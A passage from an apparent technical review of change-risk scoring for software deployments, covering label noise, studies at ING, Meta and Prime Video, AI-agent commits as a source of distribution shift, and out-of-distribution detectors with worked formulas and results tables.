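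These bugs occur when working code fails because something around it changes, much as Microsoft's July release worked until conditions shifted in November. Removing them makes sense when training a model to recognise faulty changes, but a test on the cleaned data doesn't count such failures against the score.

Labels cause similar problems in the related task of predicting which changes introduce security vulnerabilities. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared automated ways of finding past security fixes in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Two methods that used the same information agreed on only 16 fixes. They also found 113 and 145 fixes, respectively, that no other method found. Differences of that size make it risky to compare accuracy figures from studies that labelled their data differently.

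Frequent retraining is also limited because labels arrive late. Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues (2026), in *KG-Commit*, treat this delay as part of the problem and test their predictor on changes to 11 Apache projects in a simulated live stream. It reached an AUROC of 0.809, the highest of the seven methods they compared. In a live system, most of last week's changes are labeled 0 partly because nobody has had time to find their faults. Retraining every three months can therefore keep up with gradual drift, but not with the first few changes of a new kind.

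### A year of changes at a bank

Most of this evidence concerns bugs in open-source code, which are far more common than outages. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to deployment risk. It covers 175,000 changes that ING, a Dutch bank with more than 15,000 engineers, deployed between November 2022 and October 2023. These included changes to networks and hardware as well as software, and about 2.4 per cent of them caused an incident in the top two of the bank's five priority levels.

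The researchers split the data by time, training models on the first eight months, choosing thresholds on the next two, and testing on the last two. They compared three kinds of boosted trees with the bank's existing risk rules, which use factors such as the number of affected services and past incidents.

| | Precision | "Weighted recall" | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing rules | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
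| HGBC | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| XGBoost | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| LightGBM | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| LightGBM with team records | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

By AUROC, the rules barely beat guessing and the learned models do somewhat better. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it adds features, such as a team's share of successful changes, that the researchers could calculate for only about half of the changes. They left out the rest.

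The strongest features in the LightGBM model were the change's description, the component name and the assigned team. Component names are useful when a bank keeps changing the same systems, but not for scoring changes to a new system like the login team's session cache.

#### What "weighted recall" measures

Kapel and colleagues wanted a measure that rewards catching incidents, so they chose a weighted version of recall. It takes the share of incident-causing changes that the model classified correctly and the share of harmless changes that it classified correctly, then averages the two in proportion to the size of each group. Write n₁ and n₀ for the number of incident-causing and harmless changes, c₁ and c₀ for how many of each the model got right, and N for the total:

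weighted recall = (n₁/N) · (c₁/n₁) + (n₀/N) · (c₀/n₀) = (c₁ + c₀)/N

The group sizes cancel, so the measure is ordinary accuracy, the share of all changes that the model classified correctly. A model that never flagged anything would score about 0.976, because 97.6 per cent of changes are harmless. The study also counts serious incidents three or five times. If this measure includes that weighting, a model that flagged nothing would still score between 0.89 and 0.93. LightGBM's score of 0.91 is therefore not evidence that it catches incidents.

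Precision and accuracy give a rough estimate of the real recall. If the test months had the same base rate as the whole year and the extra weights didn't apply, LightGBM would have flagged about 7 per cent of changes and caught about 6 per cent of those that caused incidents, which is no better than picking at random. XGBoost would have flagged about 10 per cent and caught about 20 per cent. Rounding in the published precision could move these estimates by a quarter, and the extra weights would lower them. LightGBM's ranking does contain some information, since its AUROC is 0.67, so much of the problem may be the threshold. But the researchers chose that threshold using a similar weighted average, and they recommend LightGBM as the best model.

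The same problem affects the study's evidence on stability. To imitate real use, Kapel and colleagues retrained LightGBM every day and scored the changes week by week. They report that its weighted F2, a related average that harmless changes also dominate, stayed steady over time. At a base rate of 2.4 per cent, a week in which the model caught every incident and a week in which it missed every one could differ by as little as 2.4 percentage points in accuracy. The weighted recall fluctuated, peaking around early September, when the bank was making few changes and supervising them strictly. Because the model was retrained daily, the test can't show how quickly its predictions would get worse without retraining.

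### Other teams and other codebases

In one of the few tests of a deployment score in a new setting, Abreu and colleagues at Meta used their best language model, fine-tuned on incidents from one organisation within the company, to score changes from another. They made sure the two organisations' changes were in separate parts of the codebase. The second organisation had 160 incidents and already used its own logistic regression. The table gives the percentage of incidents above each gate.

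| Gate | Language model, original organisation | Language model, second organisation | Second organisation's own regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 5% | 26.2 | 21.9 | 11.9 |
| Top 10% | 42.3 | 39.4 | 26.3 |
| Top 50% | 88.5 | 88.8 | 84.4 |

The imported model beat the local regression at every gate. At the 10 per cent gate it caught 63 of the 160 incidents (39.4 per cent), while the regression caught 42. Allowing for a sampling error of roughly eight points either way, the imported model also did about as well as it had where it was trained. This is good evidence that the score reflected more than the quirks of one group's files.

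However, the second organisation was fairly similar to the first. Its engineers worked for the same company and used the same review tool and the same process for tracing incidents to changes. Before fine-tuning, the language model had also trained on Meta's code and past changes, which may well have included the second organisation's. Abreu and colleagues warn that results from one company may not hold elsewhere, and that their models may get worse over time and need retraining. Their test period began two months after the training data ended and lasted three months, so it gives little evidence of how a year-old score would perform.

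At Prime Video, Kurup and colleagues tried to avoid the need for transfer by leaving out features that depend on history, which soon becomes outdated there because services are created and retired quickly. They used 28 features computed from the change and the files it touches, such as nesting depth, the number of methods and the number of style violations. They got an F1 of 0.846 on Prime Video's changes and 0.771 on a sample of 22,300 changes to Apache projects.

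Those two results show that the method works on two datasets, but not that a model trained on one would work on the other, because the researchers trained a separate model on each. Their cross-validation also probably put edits to the same file in both the training and test data. A file's length and number of classes hardly change from one edit to the next, so the trees could learn to recognise particular troublesome files without being given their names. Hesamolhokama and colleagues cite an earlier finding that such overlap can inflate results when predicting which files are faulty. The risk of inflated results seems higher than usual at Prime Video, since the team looked for risky changes in the 40 packages that had the most of them.

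The paper's discussion says the model's precision of 93 per cent and recall of 79 per cent were measured on "held-out 2024 production data". But the figures are identical to the cross-validation averages, and the paper lists a time-based test split as future work. A test on projects left out of training could show whether a given nesting depth indicates the same risk in a new codebase.

### Changes written by AI agents

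AI agents are altering the mix of code changes faster than new teams or services do. According to figures that Tran and colleagues cite, GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026. Adams and colleagues report that even the changes people land at Meta have grown, with significant lines of code per change up 106 per cent in a year.

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) compared agents and people across 7.8 million commits to 1,226 open-source projects. They identified agents by the signatures that some tools leave in commits, so the commits they counted as human probably include unsigned work by agents.

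| Author | Period | Median lines changed | Median words in the message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | March 2020 to June 2021 | 16 | 7 |
| People | June 2025 to August 2026 | 21 | 9 |
| GitHub Copilot | June 2025 to August 2026 | 26 | 14 |
| Claude Code | June 2025 to August 2026 | 60 | 65 |

The researchers then removed the signatures and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The best had an AUROC of 0.859. If agents and people produced the same mix of changes, no classifier could do better than 0.5, so this figure roughly measures how far the inputs have shifted. Most of the signal came from message length and change size. A classifier that used only the code reached 0.716. Deployment scores depend on similar properties. Meta's regression uses the size of a change, and its language model takes the title and test plan as input. At ING, descriptions were the strongest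 feature.

Commits by AI agents also differ from one agent to another and change over time, so a model can't learn them once as a single category. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code's commits out of the training data, a classifier based on word frequencies separated them from human commits with an AUROC of only 0.524. For Copilot, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of its commits carried a standard template.

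#### Whether agents' changes are riskier

Several of the available studies compare the average quality of agent and human changes, but none measures whether an agent's change is as risky as a human one with the same features.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared how often projects reverted commits by AI agents and by people. Projects reverted 1.1 per cent of Claude Code's commits, against 1.6 per cent of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, the figures were 0.17 and 0.90 per cent. Projects reverted OpenHands commits more often than human ones, at 1.38 against 1.03 per cent. In a small sample, OpenHands commits also added more lines, with a median of 52 against 28 for human commits.

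They also measured how often an agent had made the last edit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. If agents make 10 per cent of a project's commits and cause a proportional share of its bugs, this should be true of about 10 per cent of fixes. The actual rate was a third of the expected rate for Claude Code, 0.38 times for OpenHands and 0.56 times for Aider. This is encouraging, but the measure counts only bugs that people fixed. Agents also fix many bugs, and if they often repair their own mistakes, the ratio leaves those mistakes out.

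*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compares 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Both groups of changes had already passed whatever review the projects required, and people had mostly given the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks. The data ends in November 2025, and much stronger agents have since replaced the ones studied.

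Together, the studies give no reason to think that agents' accepted changes were worse on average, but a score trained on human changes may still be inaccurate for them. If an agent's commits are three times as large as a person's but no more likely to fail, a model that has learned to treat large changes as risky will score them too high. This would lead to unnecessary reviews, which are safer than missed failures.

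Descriptions could cause the opposite error. Among human authors, a careful test plan may be a sign of a careful engineer, and Meta's tool warns people whose test plan is too short. Agents tend to write long descriptions whether or not the change is sound. A model that had learned to associate long descriptions with safe changes would underestimate the risk of agents' changes, including the faulty ones. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it follows from the way these models learn and would be easy to check.

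Researchers could test a score trained mostly on human changes by applying it to agent-written changes and reporting what share of the resulting incidents came from changes that scored above each gate. No published study appears to have done this. Kurup and colleagues argue that their features remain valid for AI-generated code because complexity is a property of the change, regardless of who wrote it, but they don't test this. Meta has the scores, the incident labels and a record of which changes came from agents, but Adams and colleagues don't report recall separately for agents' changes.

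### Why a later month is an easy test

A company's changes in a later month are mostly the same sort of work as those in the month before, and so are another team's changes. A score can therefore do well when tested on either set and still fail completely on new architectures and new failure modes.

The arithmetic of AUROC shows how little such failures would affect the result. AUROC is an average over the changes that caused incidents, so it splits into two parts. If u is the share of incidents that unfamiliar changes caused, then

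AUROC = (1 − u) · AUROC for familiar incidents + u · AUROC for unfamiliar incidents

Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.76 on incidents from familiar changes but only guesses on those from unfamiliar changes, which make up 5 per cent of incidents. Its overall AUROC would be 0.747. With about 300 incidents, as in Meta's main test, the sampling error is about 0.02 either way, so the drop of 0.013 would be too small to notice. Kapel and colleagues explain two predictions in detail, one for a monthly infrastructure patch and one for a routine certificate renewal, and these also show what a typical test contains.

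A more direct test would leave a whole kind of change out of training and then test the score on that kind alone. No published study of deployment risk seems to have done this, but researchers who train models to find security flaws have done something similar. Their field has a standard catalogue of weakness types, which makes it easy to leave some types out.

Results are mixed on whether vulnerability detectors work on code unlike their training data. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to pick out the vulnerable version of a piece of code. With the Qwen2.5-Coder 14B model, classifiers trained on four weakness types succeeded 79.8 per cent of the time on those types and 69.4 per cent on others, where guessing would give 50. With Llama-3.1 8B there was no drop. *VulnLLM-R*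 (2025) trained a model to reason through code before answering. On Python code, its F1 was 0.723 overall and 0.719 on weakness types left out of its training, while a version without the reasoning lost more than a third of its F1 on those types. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li et al., 2025), however, found that models trained on existing vulnerability collections generally performed poorly on an independent benchmark.

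It is unclear how much of this applies to outages. The omitted weakness types were left out of the final training, but the underlying language models' earlier training data very likely included descriptions of them. A security flaw is also often visible in the code that the detector receives, whereas Google's blank policy fields and Cloudflare's permissions change caused outages through code that was not part of the change.

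## How detectors flag unfamiliar changes

A risk score looks the same whether or not past changes support it. Several methods therefore compute a second number, which measures how unlike the training data a change is. Such a method is an out-of-distribution detector. When the login team submits the twelve files of its new session cache, the risk model might return 0.26 per cent, and a detector could mark the change as one with little history behind it. (Detectors judge one change at a time, whereas tests on a whole week's changes can pick up shifts too slight to show in any single one.)

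Write x for the features of a change and s(x) for its unfamiliarity score. The detector flags the change if

s(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold. Engineers have no sample of next year's unfamiliar changes, so they usually set τ using familiar ones. They run the detector over recent changes that played no part in fitting it, and pick the value that only 5 per cent of them exceed. This fixes the rate of false alarms but doesn't determine how many unfamiliar changes the detector will miss.

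Even if a detector wrongly flags only 5 per cent of familiar changes, most of its flags can be false alarms. In the invented example of Meta's lower-scoring half, 500 of about 90,500 changes were unfamiliar. A detector that caught 90 per cent of those would flag 450 of them, along with about 4,500 familiar changes, so ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms.

In theory there is a best possible score. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that, at any given false-alarm rate, no score catches more unfamiliar inputs than the likelihood ratio:

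s(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

p_train(x) is the density of the training data at feature values x, and p_new(x) is the density of unfamiliar changes there. Nobody knows p_new for changes that haven't been written yet. Using only p_train to detect unfamiliar changes amounts to assuming that they are equally likely at all possible feature values.

### Plain checks

The simplest detectors compare a change with stored lists and limits:

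| Check | What it stores | A change it would flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New name | Every service and component in the training data | The first change to the session cache |
| New language | Every file type in the training data | The login team's first hardware description file |
| New dependency | Every library that past changes used | The edit that brings in the cache's client library |
| New release path | Every pairing of release tool and target so far | Cloudflare's killswitch, used on an "execute" rule |
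| Out of range | The lowest and highest past value of each feature | An edit to 9,000 files, if the previous record was 6,000 |

The first four detectors have to run on the change itself, because the model's features may no longer show that a language or service is new.

Range checks rarely raise false alarms while the mix of changes stays the same, because a new change is then no more likely than any past one to set a record. With 855,282 past changes, the chance that a new change sets a record high or low in any of a dozen features is at most about one in 36,000. First uses are much more common, so a company has to choose which ones to count. Five checks that each flag 1 per cent of changes would together flag about 5 per cent.

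A range check can also catch values that more elaborate detectors miss. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from 588 features. They then multiplied one feature at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient. Most of the models became more confident as the values got larger, so detectors that relied on the models' uncertainty did worse than guessing. A range check needs no model and would catch a value 10,000 times too large by comparing it with a stored maximum.

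### Confidence in the prediction

Many detectors use the risk model's own output, on the theory that a model will be less sure of its answer when the input is strange. With p as the predicted probability of an incident, the usual scores are:

- Maximum class probability: s = 1 − max(p, 1 − p)
- Entropy: s = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
- Energy: s = −T ln(e^(f₀/T) + e^(f₁/T))

In the energy score, f₀ and f₁ are the model's raw outputs for "harmless" and "harmful" before it converts them into probabilities, and T is a constant that engineers choose.

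Researchers developed these scores mainly for classifiers that choose among many classes, such as kinds of animal. If such a model splits its probability among several classes, the picture may be unusual. Li and colleagues reject the whole approach but still describe maximum class probability as highly competitive on image benchmarks.

It suits a rare-event score badly. Nearly every change is safe, so a calibrated risk model is almost always confident, and p almost never reaches 0.5. Below 0.5, max(p, 1 − p) is simply 1 − p, and the unfamiliarity score becomes

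s = 1 − (1 − p) = p

The detector's output is then the risk score over again. Entropy also rises with p in this range, so it puts changes in the same order. The invented regression from earlier gives:

| Change | Risk score | Maximum class probability | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewords an error message | 0.15% | 99.85% | 0.016 |
| Switches on an untested code path | 0.15% | 99.85% | 0.016 |
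| Creates the distributed session cache | 0.26% | 99.74% | 0.026 |
| Adds a comment to a file with an earlier incident | 0.50% | 99.50% | 0.045 |

By both measures, the comment is the least familiar of the four. A more serious problem is that the changes that qualify for automatic approval have the lowest risk scores and therefore the highest confidence, so a detector of this kind would flag them last.

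Meta's resampling changes this only at the top of the ranking, where raw scores can exceed 0.5. Above 0.5, confidence rises again as the predicted risk grows.

The energy score can add information that the probabilities lack if a model has separate outputs for its two answers, as a fine-tuned language model does. A strange input might make both outputs unusually low, but the probabilities would not show this because they depend only on the difference between the outputs. A logistic regression has a single output, the log-odds z. Setting f₀ = 0, f₁ = z and T = 1 gives an energy score of ln(1 − p), which is highest for the changes with the lowest risk. Setting f₀ = −z/2 and f₁ = z/2 instead gives a score that is highest at p = 0.5, like entropy. Both versions make identical predictions, so the energy score of a logistic regression depends on an arbitrary choice.

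The closest evidence on rare-event scores again comes from intensive care. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested 24 detectors with models that predict which patients will die. The death rate was 12.6 per cent in the MIMIC-IV records and 6.8 per cent in the eICU records. They trained on one set of records and treated patients from the other as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for maximum class probability and for Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far an input lies from the training data.

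| Type of network | Trained on | Maximum class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | MIMIC-IV | 0.134 | 0.989 |
| ResNet | MIMIC-IV | 0.195 | 0.997 |
| Transformer | MIMIC-IV | 0.661 | 0.942 |
| Plain network | eICU | 0.512 | 0.843 |
| ResNet | eICU | 0.636 | 0.969 |
| Transformer | eICU | 0.743 | 0.841 |

An AUROC of 0.134 means that the plain network was usually more confident about patients from elsewhere than about those from its own collection. Yet the distance scores show that the unfamiliar patients were easy to recognise by their measurements. Transformers did better. Meta's incident rate is far lower than these death rates, so a risk model there is even more often confident that nothing will go wrong.

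The test was easy for distance-based detectors. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead trained on patients over 70 and treated younger patients as unfamiliar, every detector scored between 0.44 and 0.57.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task with some random variation, such as different starting weights or different samples of past changes. Their predictions should agree when the data is enough to determine the answer but may differ when it isn't, so the spread of the predictions can serve as an unfamiliarity score.

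With K models and estimates p₁ to p_K, one measure of spread is the standard deviation of the estimates. Another is their mutual information, which subtracts the average entropy of the individual estimates from the entropy of the average estimate p̄:

I = H(p̄) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_K)) / K

Suppose five models score the payments file and the cache client, each of which has an average risk of 1 per cent:

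| | The five estimates | Average | Standard deviation | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments file | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Cache client | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 4.6% | 1% | 1.8 points | 0.018 bits |

The average alone can't tell the two apart, but the spread can.

An ensemble can flag unfamiliar changes only if its models disagree where they lack data. A standard logistic regression reaches nearly the same weights from any starting point, so its copies have to be trained on different samples. Even then, an ensemble trained on CrowdStrike's early rules would have disagreed no more about the July rule than about the early ones, because every copy would have ignored the new pattern in field 21.

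Neural networks vary more, but not necessarily on data far from what they were trained on. In the test with multiplied features, ordinary ensembles also grew more confident as the corruption grew. Ulmer and colleagues explain that the open-ended regions in which each member is confident largely overlap, so the members mostly agree far from the training data. An anchored ensemble avoided the problem. It keeps its members different by pulling each one towards its own randomly chosen weights during training. It was slightly less accurate at predicting deaths, and its advantage did not carry over reliably to real groups of patients.

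### Distance from past changes

Distance-based detectors check only whether a change is close to earlier ones, regardless of its predicted risk. They work with any table of measurements. At Prime Video, Kurup and colleagues use language models only to measure properties of a change, then pass those measurements to small conventional classifiers. A detector could use the same measurements.

#### Mahalanobis distance

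Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features usually vary together. Fitting it means calculating the average of each feature over past changes, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair moves together. The distance of a new change is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Take two features, lines changed and files changed, and standardise them so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let their correlation be 0.9, since edits to more files usually involve more lines. For a change with values a and b, the formula becomes

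D² = (a² − 2(0.9)ab + b²) / (1 − 0.9²)

A change at (2, 2) is large in both respects. Its D² is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.2, so D is about 2.1. A change at (2, −2) has many lines in very few files, as a machine-generated file might. Its D² is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80, so D is about 8.9. Both points are 2.8 from the centre in ordinary distance, and a range check would probably pass both because neither value is extreme alone. If the features followed a normal distribution, about one change in eight would have a D at least as large as that of (2, 2), and practically none would have a D as large as that of (2, −2).

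A change at (0, 0) has a distance of zero no matter how new its failure mode is. The edit that switches on an untested code path gets the same distance as the reworded error message because the two changes have identical features.

A feature that never varied in the past strongly affects the distance when it changes. "Has a specific pattern in field 21" was 0 for all of CrowdStrike's earlier rules, so its variance was 0 and Σ has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a small constant to each variance. With a constant of 0.0001, a rule with the value 1 lies at a distance of at least 100. The same feature would have made no difference to a logistic regression's score. But the detector could have used this feature only if somebody had thought to measure it and the software had not dropped constant columns before fitting.

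*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) lists the method's main limits as sensitivity to errors in the covariance and the assumption that the data forms a roughly elliptical cloud. Deployment features often don't form such a cloud, because "critical service" is either 0 or 1, and most changes are small while a few are enormous.

For neural networks, engineers usually apply the formula to the model's representation instead of hand-picked features. A common version calculates an average for each class, here harmful and harmless changes, and uses the distance from a new change to the nearer average. This is the measure that barely separated dogs from the image classifier's training classes.

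#### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector finds the k past changes closest to the new one and averages their distances:

s(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Some versions use only the distance to the kth neighbour. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) measures the angle between representations instead of the straight-line distance.

A nearest-neighbour detector, which averages a change's distance to its k closest past changes, works better than Mahalanobis distance when the data falls into several clumps. The quarterly renaming tool edits 6,000 files, so it is far from the average change and gets a high Mahalanobis distance every time it runs. A nearest-neighbour detector finds its earlier runs close by, but the result depends on k. If the tool has run eight times and k is 10, two of the ten neighbours have to be ordinary changes, which are very far away and can push the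 average above the threshold. With k = 5 the tool looks familiar, but so does any odd change with five similar predecessors.

The features also have to be on comparable scales. Without standardisation, a difference of 500 lines would outweigh the difference between a critical service and a trivial one.

### Density models

Mahalanobis distance treats past changes as a single cloud. Density models can fit more complicated shapes. They estimate p_train(x) and use −log p_train(x) as the unfamiliarity score. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every past change and adds up the bumps. A Gaussian mixture sums several elliptical clouds, each with its own centre and covariance. A normalising flow is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation of the data into one simple cloud. The density at a new point depends on where the point lands in that cloud and how much the transformation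 stretches the space around it.

Autoencoders compress an input into a few numbers and try to rebuild it from them. A large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. *OOD-RL-Bench* notes that autoencoders can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well for the error to flag them.

A newer approach removes the need to fit a model for each dataset. Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026), in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, trained a transformer called ICED on artificial tables whose true densities they knew. Given a new table as reference data, it estimates the relative density at any point without further training. They compared it with other detectors on a public collection of tables, first with clean reference data and then with a few unlabelled anomalies mixed in. These are the average AUROCs:

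| Method | Clean reference data | With hidden anomalies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.879 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.871 | 0.700 |
| ICED | 0.883 | 0.767 |

A record of past deployments is more like the contaminated data, because nobody has removed the unusual changes from among hundreds of thousands. The drop therefore matters for rare kinds of change, since a detector may treat a kind with only eight or nine past examples as familiar. ICED held up best of these three, but its training used at most 2,000 reference rows and 50 features, so a company of Meta's size would probably have to train it on a small sample of its deployment history.

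### Detectors for code

Language models take text as input, so their detectors can use differences that don't appear in a table of measurements. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yan, Duong and colleagues, 2025) introduces two detectors for functions that come with a comment describing them.

The basic detector, COOD, trains only on familiar pairs of comment and code from GitHub. It represents the comment and the code separately, and training makes the two representations more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. COOD flags a new pair as unfamiliar when the similarity between its comment and code is low.

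COOD+ also learns from a few labelled examples of four kinds of unfamiliar pairs, each making up 1 per cent of its training data. It trains the similarity measure to keep these pairs apart and adds a small classifier that estimates whether a pair is familiar. It then multiplies the two results to get the final score.

| Unfamiliar input | COOD, Python | COOD+, Python | COOD, Java | COOD+, Java |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
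| Questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a programming forum | 0.866 | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.993 |
| Comments attached to the wrong code | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Comments with some words shuffled | 0.728 | 0.980 | 0.758 | 0.971 |
| Code that uses the wrong variable | 0.492 | 0.979 | 0.487 | 0.911 |
| All four together | 0.805 | 0.986 | 0.791 | 0.968 |

With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar pairs, COOD missed 94 per cent of the faulty Python functions, the kind of input most relevant to outages. COOD+ missed 6 per cent. The improvement came from the labelled examples, but the same program generated the wrong variables for both training and testing. COOD+ had therefore learned to recognise four known kinds of input. The experiments did not test whether it could also recognise a kind it had not been trained on.

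Yan and colleagues also measured the effect on code search, in which a model looks for the function that best fits a description. Their score averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so it is 1 if that answer always comes first. For an existing search model on Python code, the score fell from 0.692 to 0.659 when they replaced 15 per cent of the test pairs with unfamiliar ones. After COOD+ filtered the test set, its own search model scored 0.731. When they instead removed exactly the unfamiliar pairs, the same model scored only 0.702.

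A filter can beat one that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar pairs here only by also removing familiar pairs that the search model would have got wrong. The researchers suspect that their filter discarded poor-quality pairs. Such filtering is useful if a system may decline a query, but part of the gain comes from skipping hard questions.

These tests differ greatly from predicting incidents. The inputs were single functions with comments, and a program generated most of the unfamiliar ones. Four fifths of the test pairs were unfamiliar, whereas the share in a stream of deployments would be tiny. No function ran in a live system, and no outcome corresponded to an outage. Yan and colleagues could not test the method on ordinary defect prediction because the existing datasets mostly lack comments. The check for mismatched pairs might carry over most directly. Changes at Meta have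 a title and a test plan, and a change whose description doesn't fit the edited lines would be worth reviewing more closely.

Code that differs in a less artificial way may also be harder to detect. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, tested five code models on programs whose grammatical structure differed from that of the training programs. The models' accuracy at classifying programs fell by 12.6 to 15.7 per cent, yet the shift was almost undetectable, with no detector reaching an AUROC of 0.59. The models, including CodeBERT, are small by the standards of 2026, so larger ones might do better.

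### New services and new kinds of change

Companies create new services all the time, and much of the work on them is routine. Flagging every change to a new service would soon annoy people, but a detector that ignored new services would miss some of the unfamiliar changes it is meant to find.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied this problem in tables. Their example is an online marketplace where a model sorts listings into product categories. A detector should pass a listing from a new seller in a known category and flag a listing in a category the data has never contained, but most detectors treat both as unfamiliar. The researchers call the sellers entities. In other tables, the entities are people, courses or periods of time.

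Researchers usually test detectors by splitting a table at random, which puts nearly every seller in both the reference data and the test data. This overstates how well the detectors handle new entities. When Wu and colleagues took the familiar test rows from new entities instead, the AUROC of all eight detectors they compared fell by 5 to 16 percentage points. A company that tested a detector on a random tenth of its changes would also overestimate its performance, because most of the services in that tenth would also appear in the other nine tenths.

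Confidence and distance failed in different ways. In a table of recorded gestures, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar entities, 0.51 for known gestures from new entities, and 0.76 for a new gesture. Flagging low confidence therefore picked out the new entities before the new gesture, with an AUROC of 0.177. A distance measure caught the new gesture, with an AUROC of 0.867, but also tended to flag new entities.

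The proposed remedy, CCD, uses the existing data to simulate new entities. It removes a group of entities from the reference data, scores their rows against the remaining data, and repeats this for the other groups. The results show how ordinary rows from a new entity usually score. CCD then compares every new row with these results, using three kinds of distance as well as confidence. It gives less weight to distances that change sharply for new entities, and to confidence if it drops sharply for them. It needs no examples of unfamiliar classes.

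| Detector | Average AUROC on 14 tables |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum class probability | 0.566 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the features | 0.712 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.742 |
| CCD | 0.818 |

CCD had the highest average of 17 detectors, but on its worst table it scored 0.488, no better than guessing.

Engineers could apply the same procedure to deployment records by leaving out one service at a time and measuring how far its changes lie from those of all the others. They could then compare the session cache's first changes with the first changes to other new services, and flag them only if they were unusual for a new service. This would remove many of the false alarms that a plain check for new names produces.

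However, every table in the study had at least three classes, and the task was to spot a class missing from the data. A new kind of outage still counts as "harmful", so it is not a missing class. For deployments, the comparison could show that a change is odd for a new service, but not that it can fail in a new way.

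## Why detectors miss unfamiliar changes that look ordinary

A detector can pick up only differences that reach its input. Several of the detectors described so far use the risk model's confidence or representation as input. If training on past incidents removed a difference from that representation, the detector can't recover it.

### When two changes have the same representation

Write h(c) for the risk model's representation of a change c. The central argument runs as follows:

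1. A detector built on the risk model computes its unfamiliarity score from the representation alone, so s(c) = g(h(c)) for some function g.
2. The risk model gives a new kind of change the same representation as an old one, so h(c_new) = h(c_old).
3. The two changes therefore have the same unfamiliarity score, whatever g is.
4. The threshold lets the old change through, as it does nearly all familiar changes.
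5. It therefore lets the new change through as well.

The function g could be Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbour score or something nobody has invented yet. Combining several such detectors doesn't help, because the combination is still a function of h(c).

Exact matches are common when a model uses a dozen hand-picked features. A language model will rarely give two different texts identical representations, but a weaker version of the argument covers near matches. Let δ be the total variation distance between familiar and unfamiliar changes, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one region of the representation. The changes that a detector flags make up one such region, so

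share of unfamiliar changes flagged ≤ share of familiar changes flagged + δ

If δ is 0.1 and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar changes, it can catch at most 15 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

The argument depends on the first premise, so it doesn't apply to a detector that has other information. A detector with a list of every library used in past changes would distinguish the login team's switch to the distributed cache from a reworded error message, even if the risk model represents them identically. But the list wouldn't help it distinguish two changes that use the same libraries.

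### How training removes the difference

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's representation may lack the information a detector needs. The paper divides an input's information into a part that determines its label and an independent part that identifies its domain, such as being an X-ray. If all the training data comes from one domain, the domain information never helps to predict a label. The paper proves that an ideal learner, which keeps only the information it needs to predict labels, therefore learns a representation with no information about the domain.

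Suppose every login edit so far has used the central database. Because that fact has never distinguished harmful edits from harmless ones, an ideal learner would leave it out of its representation. If a new edit then switched login to a cache, the representation would not reflect the change.

Real networks discard less than the ideal learner. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an image network on each of 11 narrow collections, such as tissue slides and satellite photographs. They tested detectors on classes they had left out of the same collection, and on images from elsewhere, such as handwritten digits. They also tried a second network with broad earlier training and no fine-tuning on the collection. These are the average AUROCs for nearest-neighbour detectors, leaving out one collection that the researchers treat as an outlier:

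| Representation | Missing class, same domain | Different domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.761 | 0.911 |
| Separate network, not fine-tuned | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| Separate network first, then the fine-tuned one | 0.758 | 0.992 |

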